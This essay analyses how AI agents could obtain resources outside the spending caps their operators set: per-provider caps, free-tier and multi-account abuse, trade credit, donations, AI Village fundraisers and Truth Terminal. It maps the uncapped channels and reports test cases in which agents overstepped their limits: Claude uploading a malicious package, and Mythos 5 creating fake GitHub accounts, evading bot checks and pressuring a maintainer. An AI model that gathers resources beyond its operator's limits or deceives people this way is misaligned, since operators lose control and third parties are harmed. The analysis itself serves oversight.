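# How AI agents can gain resources outside their payment caps

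## What a spending cap on an AI agent measures

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. It runs commands, calls other software over the internet and, increasingly, buys things. The operator is the person or firm that deploys the agent and is responsible for it. A provider is a firm that supplies what the agent uses, such as computing power, a database or access to a model. A spending cap is a limit, enforced outside the model, on what the agent may pay through one payment system in a given period, such as $100 a month.

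Operators want caps mostly because they pay for their agents' mistakes. Stripe, a payments company, lets software agents buy services on a person's behalf. Under its developer terms for this (Stripe, 2026), the operator is responsible for every transaction the agent makes, including purchases that nobody reviewed, that exceeded the agent's authority, or that a bug or hallucination caused. The only exception is a technical error on Stripe's side. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* quotes a developer, Patrick Hughes, who imagines an agent that retries a faulty request to a metered service all night and has spent $400 by morning on a $5 job. A smaller mistake seems to have really happened. According to a commenter quoted in the same article, the person in Cloudflare and Stripe's demonstration video asks for the address superseal.club, and the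 agent registers superseal.cc.

Another reason to cap an agent's spending is to limit what it can do, which matters more than the size of the bill to people who worry about capable agents. Money buys computing power, accounts, phone numbers and other people's work. An agent that has gathered a lot of these can do more than its operator planned, whether by its own choice or because someone has taken control of it, and it may be harder to stop.

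A spending cap can limit the operator's losses on a payment system by counting only the money that leaves through that system. Limiting the agent's resources would require counting everything the agent receives, and the operator's payments are only part of that.

### Payment rails

A payment rail is a system that moves money from payer to payee, such as a card network or a bank transfer system. A newer kind uses stablecoins, which are blockchain tokens that their issuers try to keep at a fixed value, usually one US dollar.

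Agents use more than one payment rail because of fees. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), an empirical study of agents that trade online, gives Stripe's standard US rate for online card payments as 2.9% plus $0.30, and puts settlement (when the seller receives the money) at one to three business days. These terms are fine for a person buying shoes, but if an agent buys a single database query for one cent, the fixed part of the fee is thirty times the price. So cards, and tokens that stand in for cards, suit subscriptions and domain names, while stablecoins suit payments of a few cents or less.

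### One purchase, step by step

On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare, a web hosting and infrastructure company, announced a protocol it had designed with Stripe. The protocol lets an agent open an account with a provider and buy things there without a person filling in any forms. Stripe's product for this is called Stripe Projects. The sequence below follows Cloudflare (2026), with details from Stripe and other providers.

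A person logs in to Stripe on their own computer and asks a coding agent to build a website and put it online at a new address. The agent chooses the details of the purchase. It first requests a catalogue of services, which lists plans and prices as structured data, and then picks a domain registration from Cloudflare.

Stripe then attests to the logged-in user's identity, in effect vouching to Cloudflare that this is the person behind the email address. If the address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare opens one immediately; otherwise, the user grants the agent access through an ordinary permission screen. Cloudflare then returns credentials (secret keys that its systems accept as proof of permission), which the agent uses from then on.

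Stripe then attaches a shared payment token to the agent's request. The token is a limited reference to a payment method that Stripe has on file, according to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*. The seller can charge it, but neither the seller nor the agent learns the card number. Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* lists the fields that define a token, including the seller it is meant for, a currency, the maximum amount the seller can capture and, optionally, an expiry date. The agent's side can also revoke the token. *Stripe* (Mestci, 2026), a write-up of a talk by the product's lead, reports that a developer enters a payment method once and Stripe then makes a separate token for each provider. Cloudflare registers the domain and charges its token. Legally, the sale is between Cloudflare and the operator, with Stripe as go-between.

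The cap applies at the moment of the charge. Prisma, a database company that also sells through Stripe Projects, has a top plan at $129 a month. *Your agent can now provision Prisma Postgres through Stripe* (Lahtinen, 2026) explains that if the limit for Prisma is $100 and the agent tries to upgrade to that plan, the upgrade fails before anything changes. Usage charges on top of a subscription count towards the same limit. *Stripe Projects*, a guide from Kernel, which rents out web browsers for agents, also warns that charges above the limit will fail.

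This is stronger than an instruction in the agent's prompt because Stripe's systems refuse the charge regardless of the model's reasoning. But the agent's toolset includes the command that changes the limit, with an option to skip its prompts, so an operator who wants to keep the limit out of the agent's reach should control who can run that command. Stripe tells platforms that build on its provisioning system to get fresh approval from a user before they raise a limit. Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform* also cautions developers against assuming that a service stops, or keeps running, when its limit is reached, because that depends on the provider. A provider that bills after the fact may already have supplied something it can no longer charge for.

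According to InfoQ, this process still needs a human to log in to Stripe the first time, accept the provider's terms, set up billing, and decide whether to merge code. The terms may not need much attention, since Stripe's tool has a setting that accepts them without a prompt.

### Why $100 per provider is not $100

Cloudflare reports that Stripe limits an agent to $100 a month at each provider by default. Kernel's guide gives the default as "often" $50. Neither company explains the difference, and an operator would do better to check the setting than to rely on either number.

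More importantly, the cap applies to "any one provider". If each of *n* providers may charge up to *L* dollars a month, the agent may spend up to *n* × *L*. Stripe lists more than 60 providers in its documentation, so the default of $100 each allows at least $6,000 a month in principle. I doubt any agent comes near that, and many services in the catalogue have free plans. But the ceiling changes with the number of providers, without anyone deciding to change it. When Banna announced custom limits for each provider in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, the catalogue had 49 providers, so the ceiling would have been $4,900.

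Stripe also offers a "global" limit, which, despite its name, is a default that applies to each provider separately. In the example in Stripe's documentation, a global limit of $100 allows a total of $300 across three providers. Lahtinen describes the limit as a single cap across everything in a project, but Stripe's documentation is more authoritative because Stripe enforces the limit.

To cap total spending, the operator has to set a limit for each provider so that the limits add up to the budget. This makes the budget somewhat less flexible. If $100 is split evenly over five providers, each gets $20, which covers Prisma's $10 plan but not its $49 one, even if the other four providers charge nothing that month. Any provider the operator forgets gets the default limit.

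Cloudflare suggests that customers who raise the Stripe limit set budget alerts on their Cloudflare account. These alerts are emails, and Cloudflare's *Budget alerts* page states that they do not pause or cap usage.

### Approval in Link and payment by stablecoin

Stripe's consumer wallet, Link, puts a person where Stripe Projects puts a number. The agent submits a spend request with an explanation, the person approves it on a phone or computer, and Link then releases either a one-time card or a payment token. Hill, in *Giving agents the ability to pay*, says that Link can restrict the card or token by amount, currency and merchant. Muse, Meta's personal assistant, pays this way. As of October 2026 each purchase still needed the user's approval, and the option of approving a budget once and leaving the rest to the agent was a future feature, according to Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes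 de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026). (The title refers to Stripe's claim that agents' purchases through Link multiplied by 38 in a month. Stripe gave no absolute number, so the starting point may have been tiny.)

Having a person approve each purchase can catch problems that a monthly cap can't, such as a purchase that is cheap but wrong. Total spending is then limited only by what the person keeps agreeing to. This works for a few purchases a week but is impractical for thousands of one-cent requests.

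Those small requests are what x402 is for. The protocol takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a status code in the web's basic protocol. The exchange, as Circle sets it out, is short:

1. The agent asks a server for something that costs money.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
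4. The server verifies the payment and delivers.

x402 requires no account or identity attestation, which is its main difference from the Cloudflare and Stripe arrangement. Cloudflare's *x402* page describes the lack of accounts, sessions and keys as a feature of the standard.

Fireblocks, a company that holds digital assets for businesses, says its own x402 agent has no spending limit in its code, so the cap has to be set outside the agent. Fireblocks offers two ways to do this. The first is the balance, since the agent has its own vault and can't spend more than the vault holds. The second is a set of rules that Fireblocks applies before it signs a payment, such as a maximum per payment, a maximum per hour or day, a list of permitted recipients, and a human approver above some amount. A daily maximum covers all payments from the vault, whoever receives them, so it is closer to a limit on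 total spending than Stripe's limit per provider. A mistake costs more, though, because nobody can reverse a stablecoin transfer.

Assume from here on that every cap holds, so that no agent breaks, raises or tricks its way past a limit.

### What the payment record leaves out

Even a perfect cap counts only payments. To see how much that omits, take everything an agent obtains in a month and value each item at its market price, meaning what a paying customer would have to give for it. Some of that value the agent paid for through the capped rail. Call the remainder uncapped value: the market price of what the agent obtains, minus what it pays for it through the capped rail. Then, by definition,

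value obtained = capped payments + uncapped value.

In symbols, V = P + U. A cap of C guarantees that P is at most C, so V is at most C + U, but the cap does not limit U. This follows from the definitions alone and proves nothing about any real agent. The empirical question is how large U gets and through which channels.

Two invented agents each have a cap of $100 a month. Agent A pays $80 for hosting and a database at normal prices and obtains nothing else, so its V is $80 and its U is zero. Agent B pays the same $80 to the same two providers on the same days, so an operator comparing the two payment records will find them identical. That month, Agent B also receives a promotional credit for $300 of computing power that it would otherwise have had to buy, uses $150 of computing time on a volunteer's machine, and takes $60 of data from a supplier that will invoice it next month. Its U is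 $510 and its V is $590, more than seven times Agent A's.

The numbers are made up, but the proportions could be realistic. With the launch in April, Cloudflare offered startups that incorporate through Stripe's company-formation service $100,000 in credits, a thousand times the default monthly cap.

The supplier's $60 invoice adds $60 to Agent B's U this month. If the operator pays it next month through the capped rail, P rises by $60 with nothing new obtained, so U falls by $60 and the invoice's net effect over the two months is zero. If nobody pays it, the $60 stays in U. If an agent receives cash and then spends it, only the purchase counts. A credit tied to one provider counts at its list price only if the agent would have bought the service anyway; otherwise, the list price overstates the credit's value. U can be negative, for example when an agent pays full price for a domain name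 that nobody wants.

By this definition, U also includes money that the operator pays by another route. Kernel notes that it may bill customers through billing details they already have on file, which takes the charge outside the payment token. According to The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents*, Stripe has also launched a service that lets agents settle invoices and move money out of a business account, with spending limits promised for the weeks after launch. With this service, the operator can choose which accounts an agent may use and when a person must approve a transfer. These gaps matter in practice, but the operator controls each of these routes and can limit it separately. The operator can't do this when the value comes from someone else.

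### Six channels

A resource channel is any way an agent can receive something of value, with or without payment. The table lists six channels that a payment cap doesn't limit.

| Channel | Who bears the cost | Does that party consent? | Form in which the value arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free tiers, trials and promotional credits | The provider | Yes, within the terms of the offer; no if someone claims a once-only allowance many times | Service, or credit tied to one provider |
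| Donations | The donor | Yes, if the donor knows what the gift is for | Mostly cash; sometimes credit or service |
| Persuading people to pay | The person persuaded | In form; a lie can empty the consent of meaning | Cash, or a service that the person buys |
| Trade credit, invoices and postpaid accounts | The provider until the operator pays, and for good if nobody does | Yes to the delay, no to the default | Service |
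| Barter and exchange in kind | The other party, which gets something in return | Yes, though the agent's operator may not have agreed to what the agent gives up | Service, or credit tied to one provider |
| Misused and stolen credentials | The holder of the account, or the provider if it waives the charge | No | Service |

Uncapped value (U) measures what an agent receives outside its cap, not its profit. In a barter, for example, an agent that writes code for another firm in exchange for $200 of computing time has a U of $200, even though it gave something in return.

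The last column matters because the agent can use credit and services without a payment rail, but needs one to spend cash. If its only rail has a monthly cap on payments, a gift of $500 can't push its purchases above the cap. But where the only limit is the balance of a wallet, as in the simplest of the Fireblocks set-ups, a stranger who sends the agent $500 raises the limit by $500 without the operator's agreement.

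## Free tiers, trials and promotional credits

Many providers give away part of what they sell, hoping that some people who try it will later pay. An agent can take up these offers without deceiving anyone.

A free tier is an allowance, usually small, that a customer can use for as long as the provider offers it. A free trial gives access to a paid plan for a limited time, after which the customer pays or loses access. A promotional credit is a balance that the customer can spend only on the provider's own services.

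Cursor, which makes a coding tool built around agents, has offered a free tier and a trial. In Stripe's April 2026 talk *How AI changes the fight against fraud*, Cursor's product manager Jacob Witt says the company designed the trial to feel like the paid plan, with generous usage. The free plan covers a few minutes of use, or a couple of requests.

Promotional credits vary far more in size. Okta, a company that sells sign-in software, reports that in July 2026 Amazon's cloud business offered new customers $100 in credits, and another $100 if they completed certain activities. Startups can get up to $350,000 from Google and between $25,000 and $100,000 from Anthropic. Cloudflare offers $100,000 to startups that incorporate through Stripe. A founder has to apply for startup credits or set up a company first, so an agent is unlikely to get them without its operator knowing, but it can spend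 credits the operator already has.

### Why free computing is worth taking

An ordinary software company spends almost nothing to serve a free account, and few people would bother to steal one. But every prompt to an AI service uses computing power that someone has to pay for. Witt recalls that a request to Cursor's agent used to run for about ten seconds and cost two or three cents. Requests now run for 20 or 30 minutes, and a single one can cost $100, which is Stripe's default monthly cap for a whole provider.

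Free computing is also easy to resell. Anyone with an account at a model provider can run other people's prompts through it and charge for the answers. This makes a credit for model use closer to cash than a credit for domain names, for example.

AI companies keep making these offers because they bring in customers. Emily Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, argues in Every's *‘AI & I’ with Emily Glassberg Sands* that free computing now does the job that paid advertising used to do. She describes a large AI company whose trials cost it $25 each in model use, with only 4% of them converting to paid plans. The cost of winning one paying customer is the cost of a trial divided by the conversion rate:

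$25 ÷ 0.04 = $625.

The company pays for 25 trials to gain one customer, and spends $600 of the $625 on the 24 people who never pay. According to Sands, the great majority of these non-payers were abusers who had never intended to buy.

In Fortune's *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking*, Roberts (2026) reports that one Stripe client's conversion rate rose from 1 in 25 to 1 in 3 after it blocked fraudulent accounts. (One in 25 is 4%, so this may be the same company, though neither source names it.) If the client lost no paying customers, it must have blocked about 88 of every 100 trials, leaving 12 trials and the same 4 customers. At $25 a trial, each customer would then cost $75. But the conversion rate would also be 1 in 3 if blocking had left only 6 trials and 2 customers, so it can't show whether the client lost any.

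### One allowance or many

An agent that opens one free account in its operator's name, within the provider's terms, is using the offer as the provider intended. If it does this at several providers, the combined allowances could add up to a useful amount, but each provider has agreed to the part it gives.

Multi-account abuse means opening many accounts under different identities to repeatedly claim an allowance meant to be claimed once. In an example from Stripe's talk *How to prevent free trial abuse in SaaS and AI products*, a trial offers 10,000 tokens (the small pieces of text providers use to meter model use), and someone who creates 200 accounts gets 2 million tokens for free. Only the expense and effort of creating more accounts limit the total. In the talk's most extreme case, one user created more than 86,000 accounts at an AI company in 2025 and never made a legitimate payment.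 Stripe describes this as a coordinated attack by bad actors and does not suggest that an agent did it on its own initiative.

Free trial abuse is harder to define because it depends on intent. Stripe's *Defend against customer abuse, from sign-up to usage* describes it as signing up with no intent to pay, for example by using a prepaid card or cancelling as soon as access begins. But careful people often cancel a trial on the first day so that they don't forget, and many providers allow it. An agent told by its operator to try a service and avoid a bill could produce the same pattern with one account. Lin and Wang's *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* describes it somewhat more narrowly, as behaviour that violates common trial terms, such as repeated sign-ups. Stripe's counts of abusive trials may therefore include some behaviour that providers dislike but permit.

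### Stripe's figures for 2026

Most of the published numbers come from Stripe. It handles payments for a large share of AI companies, so it can see patterns that a single provider can't. It also sells Radar, the tool it recommends against this abuse, so it has a commercial reason to describe the problem as large and growing.

The numbers appeared between March and May. Plushcap (2026), a site that summarises company blogs, includes one from a March Stripe post. Lin and Wang's post is also from March. The talk with Witt took place in April at Stripe's annual conference, for which Stripe (2026) also issued an announcement. Bakouch's post, *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*, followed in May.

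| Figure | What it counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.4% | Sign-ups at AI companies involved in multi-account abuse | Plushcap, March |
| About 7% | Sign-ups at AI companies by multi-account abusers | Sands in Every |
| 14% | New accounts at AI companies suspected of multi-account abuse | Stripe, talk, April |
| One in six | Attempted sign-ups at AI services by a "bad actor" | Stripe, announcement, April |
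| More than one in six | Sign-ups at AI companies linked to multi-account abuse | Bakouch, May |
| 6.2 times | Rise in abusive trials detected, November 2025 to February 2026 | Lin and Wang, March |
| 4 times | Rise in free trial abuse over six months | Sands in Every |
| More than double | Rise in free trial abuse over six months | Stripe, April; Sands in Roberts, May |

Different definitions could explain some of the gap between the shares. A "bad actor" might be a card thief or someone who plans to leave a bill unpaid, so one in six attempts could come from bad actors while 7% of sign-ups come from multi-account abusers. But Bakouch applies "more than one in six" to multi-account abuse alone, which is over twice the March figure. Perhaps the abuse grew that quickly, Stripe got better at detecting it, or someone worded a sentence loosely. Stripe doesn't explain the difference, so a fair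 estimate is that multi-account abuse makes up between 7% and 17% of sign-ups at AI companies that use Stripe.

A share of sign-ups also differs from a share of people, because one person can sign up thousands of times. Someone whose attempt fails may try again, so the count can include attempts that gained them no free computing.

The growth figures are harder to reconcile. A company that had measured a sixfold rise would be unlikely to describe it as "more than double". The periods differ, and Lin and Wang count trials that Stripe's models detected, a number that would rise if the models improved or if AI companies offered more trials. None of the three figures gives the share of trials that were abusive.

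The best evidence on the size of each theft is Lin and Wang's report that Radar blocked more than 550,000 risky trials at four fast-growing AI businesses in two months. They estimate that this saved $4.4 million in computing costs, or $8 per trial. The provider's cost is probably below the market price, so a trial may be worth somewhat more than $8 to an agent outside its cap. At $8 to $25 each, one trial adds modestly to a $100 budget, and an abuser needs many of them. One legitimate $100,000 startup credit is worth as much as 4,000 trials at $25.

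The number of fraudulent trials is large, though. In the April talk, Stripe said its models detect an average of 155,000 a day across its network. Sands told Every that Stripe was blocking 250,000 a week at one large AI company, which is nearly a quarter of the network-wide rate if the figures are comparable. In its announcement, Stripe also claimed 3.3 million blocked sign-ups in a month at eight AI businesses.

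None of these figures separates agents from people running ordinary scripts. Sands told Roberts that thieves use agents to consume tokens within minutes, too fast for a fraud team to step in. People direct the agents in that account, so it is not evidence that agents seek out free trials by themselves.

### A reseller built on $100 credits

Okta describes a business, Poison Claude, that turns free credits into income by selling access to Anthropic's models for 5–15% of the official price per token. According to its website, it keeps a pool of accounts holding promotional credits, such as the $100 Amazon offers, and sends each customer's prompts through one of them. Okta thinks this access probably came from fraudulent registrations. A configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 users, 872 of them active. People run the business, and Okta does not report that an agent initiated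 any of it.

At these prices, a $100 credit brings the reseller between $5 and $15. The reseller loses money if obtaining an account costs more than that, after allowing for accounts the provider closes early. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers*, which summarises an analysis by Matt Lenhard, argues that resale only works if the tokens are free or nearly free, so any added difficulty pushes fraudsters towards easier targets.

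Friction deters people less when they want the computing for their own use, because the credit may be worth its full $100 to them. A check that adds $20 to the cost of each account would make reselling unprofitable but still leave such a person $80 ahead. An agent that runs out of computing power halfway through a task is in the same position, so defences that stop resellers might not stop it.

The reseller's customers also get value that a payment cap doesn't count. An operator who spends $100 at 5–15% of the list price gets model use that would cost $667 to $2,000 at full price. These customers may well be running agents, since Poison Claude explains how to connect Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to its service. However, the list price overstates what they get, because Okta warns that such resellers can read every prompt, may substitute a cheaper model, and can lose their accounts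 without notice.

The seller of a second service, which has nearly 970 users according to The Hacker News, says it runs on startup credits. Okta found a trace of Google's platform in an example in the seller's documentation but not when it tested the service, so the claim depends mostly on the seller's word.

Okta also logged over 105,000 attempts, probably by bots, from only 251 internet addresses to sign up for an AI video company's service, which offers a free trial. Okta's original post dates the attempts to between 1 June 2023 and 1 July 2026, but *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), a later Okta article, places them all within one month of 2026. A misprint of 2023 for 2026 would explain the difference. Over one month, the attempts would average about 3,500 a day, compared with fewer than 100 a day over three years.

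### What the defences cost

The main defence is to recognise that several accounts belong to one person. A provider acting alone may see only a new name and email address. Lin and Wang explain that Stripe can also check whether the same card has started trials elsewhere on its network, and whether those trials ended in a successful charge. Radar, Stripe's fraud-detection tool, combines this history with signals about the device and the email domain. Bakouch reports that ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, used Radar to block 2,000 users a day from abusing its free tier.

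Device checks can block honest agents. Fingerprint's *AI token fraud prevention*, a product page from a company that identifies devices, promotes one free allowance per device instead of one per email address. Its sample code refuses free credits to every virtual machine (a simulated computer, many of which can run on one physical machine). Many agents run on virtual machines in data centres, so the code would turn away an agent claiming its operator's only allowance, even though the same page promises to let through AI agents that carry a digital signature.

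Some companies have blocked virtual cards, which are card numbers issued for a single use or a short time. They suit abusers because the number can stop working before the first charge. But Sands says that virtual cards make up about 15% of legitimate card transactions at AI companies on Stripe. A ban would lose less than that share, because some of those customers would switch to an ordinary card. It would probably affect agents more than people, because the one-time cards that Link gives agents are virtual cards.

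Another option is to stop offering trials. Stripe advises against this because trials help companies grow, but Cursor did it and appears to have lost little. When Witt interviewed for a job at Cursor, it did not ask for a card at the start of a trial, and free trials were using about as much computing as some groups of paying customers, or more. Cursor then began to require a card, and conversions fell less than it had feared. Later it removed trials altogether. Witt says trials made little difference to how many customers went on to pay, even among those Cursor had good reason to trust. But many developers already knew Cursor by then, and an unknown company may have no other way to show people that its product works.

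Cursor also had to stop waiving charges for requests that ended in an error, because some users had learned to exploit the policy to get finished code for free. After the change, its forum filled with complaints from self-described ordinary customers. The company almost reversed the decision before it concluded that bots had written many of the complaints.

Okta recommends passkeys, which are sign-in keys held on a device, and says it has not yet seen one used in any sign-up fraud it tracks. But Okta sells passkey support, and fraudsters have little reason to use passkeys while most providers accept something easier. Proof of identity is a stricter check, though it also burdens honest customers. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would ask some new customers for a government identity document and a live selfie.

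### Accounts that agents open under an attested identity

When an agent opens a Cloudflare account, Stripe vouches for the user, which could make multi-account abuse harder. Cloudflare links the agent to any existing account under the user's email address, so an agent working under one Stripe login can't collect Cloudflare's free allowance twice just by asking again, even from a different machine.

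How much Stripe's assurance helps depends on how hard it is to get a second Stripe login. Someone with several email addresses might be able to open several accounts, and Cloudflare would treat each as a different person vouched for by Stripe. Cloudflare also invites any platform with signed-in users to take Stripe's role. If some platforms check their users less carefully, abusers will prefer those. Checks based on how a person types or moves a mouse can't work when nobody visits the sign-up page, so the platform has to check users itself at an earlier stage.

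Providers may also lack fraud scores for agents that request only a free plan. Stripe's payment tokens carry these scores to the seller, but Cloudflare describes a token as coming with a request for a paid service, so a provider may get only the attestation when an agent signs up for free. The provider could make up for the missing score by asking for a stable identifier for each verified person and granting one free allowance per identifier. Neither company has published figures on whether attested accounts are abused less.

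Attestation makes it easier to collect one allowance from each of many providers. A person might give up after five sign-up forms, but an agent with a catalogue of more than 60 providers has no forms to fill in. This is legitimate if the providers' terms allow it, and it may become a bigger source of free resources for ordinary agents than multi-account abuse.

### Have agents opened free accounts unprompted?

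Agents have opened free accounts without anyone asking them to, but there is no known case of an agent doing so to collect a free allowance. The known cases come from security tests in which the agent needed an account for some other goal.

One of them involved Anthropic's Claude. Willison (2026), a developer who blogs about AI, quotes Anthropic's account of a test that was supposed to have no internet access but did. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. It set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. To do so it needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, and getting one took further steps.

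The other case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times in July 2026 and found that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 runs. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. The Record reports that the agent opened several accounts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and got around measures to keep bots out. AISI had switched off the model's safety filters for the test. In its technical paper, which Willison quotes, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

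The testers set a goal, and the agents chose to open these accounts to reach it. In contrast, a Russian-speaking fraudster directed the operation behind the automated sign-ups in Fingerprint's *6 takeaways from Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Report for fraud and risk teams* (2026). The tests suggest that some agents can open several accounts under false identities and will do so when a task seems to call for it. An agent that reaches the limit of a free tier halfway through a job would have a similar reason to open another account, but nobody has published a test of whether agents do this.

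## Donations to agents

A donation is money or a service that someone gives with nothing owed in return. Agents already ask for donations, mostly on behalf of charities. Whether a donation adds to an agent's resources depends on who can withdraw the money.

Raising money through an ordinary fundraising website takes four steps. The agent writes an appeal and spreads it. A platform such as JustGiving takes the donor's payment. The platform credits the money to a named beneficiary, usually a charity or the person who opened the page. The beneficiary then withdraws the money to a bank account. An agent can write the appeal and perhaps open the page, but it gains nothing unless it can withdraw the money or someone does so on its behalf.

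If a charity withdraws the donated money, the agent's uncapped value is zero, however much the agent raised. If the operator withdraws it, the agent benefits only if the operator then spends more on the agent. If the agent can move the money into a wallet that has no limit, everything it buys with that money is uncapped value.

### The AI Village fundraisers

AI Digest, a project that runs public experiments with AI, hosts the AI Village. Each agent there has its own computer, and the agents share a group chat while viewers watch online. The agents' first goal, set in April 2025, was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible.

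Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that four agents ran for about two hours a day for 30 days, or 240 hours in total. (AI Digest's summary gives 38 days, probably because it counts weekends.) The first four were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. The organisers replaced all but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with newer models during the run. The agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, a total of $1,984, or about $8.27 per hour of work.

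Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the JustGiving page, ran an account on X (formerly Twitter), answered questions from the public and sent a press release. The other agents spent much of their time writing documents for one another.

The agents also had a lot of human help. Viewers could type into the chat, and one had to tell Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it had invented the email address it was trying to send a thank-you note to. The organisers urged the agents to stop writing reports and do something else. Some viewers were less helpful and got the agents to play Wordle or write maths exercises in Spanish.

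On 2 April 2026, the organisers set the same goal again for a group of much more capable agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) counts 17 donors, an average of $30 each. According to its summary, which was written by a Claude model and may contain errors, the agents made a 29-page campaign site, two videos and two games.

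*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the fall in donations from 2025 to 2026 mainly to a smaller audience. Viewers had given most of the money in 2025, and in 2026 they were less excited. The organisers had closed the chat to humans, so viewers could no longer talk to the agents. Agents had also become an ordinary part of many people's work, so a fundraiser run by them was less novel.

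The agents made this worse by promoting their charity appeal mostly to other AIs, few of which have money to give. Claude Opus joined ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, and wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments there.

For the first 12 days, the agents also had the wrong target, because they thought the 2025 total was $232. They had already passed that amount when an organiser corrected them. The mistake probably didn't reduce donations much. The campaign had raised $300 by then and raised another $210 in the next ten days, so the daily rate fell slightly after the agents learned how far behind they were.

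These two fundraisers can't show whether newer models are better or worse at raising money, because the models, the audience, the charity and the rules all changed at once. In 2026, for example, the organisers introduced a tool for requesting approval before contacting strangers, and a bug lost the first day's requests. With only 17 donors, one generous person could have changed the result. The amount of work is also uncertain. Tekofsky says the aim was to run the agents for a similar number of hours, but AI Digest's page appears to list 93 agent hours for 2026. If those are comparable to the 240 hours in 2025, the amount raised per hour fell by about a third, to $5.48, while the total fell by about three quarters.

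None of the $2,494 raised over the two years reached an agent. In *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, an appeal on a site for programmers, Gemini (gemini-3-1-pro) directs donors to Every.org or the charity's own donation page and promises that "the agents do not touch the funds". The agents therefore gained no uncapped value from donations in either year, and the totals can't show whether gifts could cover an agent's running costs.

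### Identity checks, bans and attention

An agent would have had a harder time raising money for itself, because fundraising platforms need to know whom they are paying. A registered charity is usually easy to verify, and the person who opens a page for it can't withdraw the money. When a page pays an individual, the platform or its payment company generally asks for a legal name, proof of identity and a bank account. Anti-money-laundering laws require many payment firms to make these checks.

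An agent has no legal identity of its own to present when a donation platform checks who is withdrawing money. If its operator passes the check, the money goes to the operator's bank account, and the operator decides what happens to it. If the agent uses a false identity, it risks losing everything it has raised. An operator can still raise money for an agent openly, but the check leaves a person answerable for the money.

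Agents also have trouble reaching donors. In 2025, Reddit suspended o1's account for being a bot before the agent could post an appeal for donations. The Claude models refused to tick a box saying "I am not a robot". According to AI Digest, by the last day the agents had lost the use of both their X accounts because of suspension or access problems.

Some of these obstacles depend on how the model behaves. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 got around GitHub's measures against bots, so a refusal by a 2025 model is weak evidence that later models will refuse. But more capable agents still often need a person to vouch for them. AI Digest reports that a human used a post on X to verify Gemini's account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The same person later donated to the 2026 campaign.

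Agents may find it harder to get attention than to get an account. GPT-5.4 had barely ten followers on X in 2026, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had attracted hundreds the year before. If many agents start asking for money, each will probably get less, because much of the first fundraiser's appeal was its novelty.

### Truth Terminal and its bitcoin

The best-known gift to an AI went to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on X. Andy Ayrey created it by fine-tuning Llama 70B, an open model, on conversations with a modified version of Claude, according to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

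In July 2024, the bot discussed its plans with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen on X, including one to launch a cryptocurrency token. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that Andreessen called its terms "acceptable", asked for its wallet address and sent $50,000 in bitcoin. No fundraising platform was involved to choose a beneficiary or check anyone's identity.

Truth Terminal is weak evidence that an agent can raise money on its own, because Ayrey was involved in the appeal. He said the bot's posts were its own, but he filtered them before they went out. He told CIP that he also selects among the model's possible continuations and steers it towards the more novel ones.

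Humans also controlled the wallet. In October 2024, Ayrey said that he controlled it and planned to transfer it to a legal entity, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. All Global News' *Truth Terminal*, a weaker source, reports that withdrawing the bitcoin required both Ayrey and a council. According to Coinlive, Ayrey later announced that a foundation had held the wallets since early 2025. He compared the arrangement to "guardianship" and said the eventual aim was for Truth Terminal to become an independent entity.

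Truth Terminal's financial arrangement resembles a trust, in which people hold money for the bot's stated aims and decide how to spend it. A paper quoted in the online essay *ode to tunnel vision* describes Truth Terminal as a chatbot that independently manages its own wallet, which contradicts what Ayrey has said. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) says instead that Andreessen knowingly gave the money to Ayrey and that both men played along with the story. This seems closer to the truth, but a council and a foundation would be odd things to set up for a personal gift.

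Strangers later gave the wallet much more than Andreessen had. In October 2024, an anonymous developer created GOAT, a memecoin inspired by a joke religion in the bot's posts. A memecoin's price depends almost entirely on how much attention it gets. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* reports that people gave the wallet nearly two million GOAT, and that it was also allocated over $7 million worth of another token. At The Defiant's late-October price of $0.39, two million GOAT would be worth about $780,000.

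Some of these tokens were more like speculative payments for advertising than ordinary gifts. Someone who creates a token and sends part of it to a famous bot may hope that the bot will mention it and so raise the value of the rest, though the bot owes nothing in return.

The tokens' quoted values are also less reliable than a bank balance. GOAT fell by nearly 60% that October, after a spelling mistake in one of the bot's posts led traders to suspect that a human was writing them. A large holder who sells quickly pushes the price down further. In January 2025, the bot's finance committee and Ayrey sold some of its FARTCOIN, another memecoin, privately and required the buyer not to resell in a way that would affect the market price, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*. An agent selling such tokens on its own might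 get much less than their quoted value.

### A gift that an agent could spend

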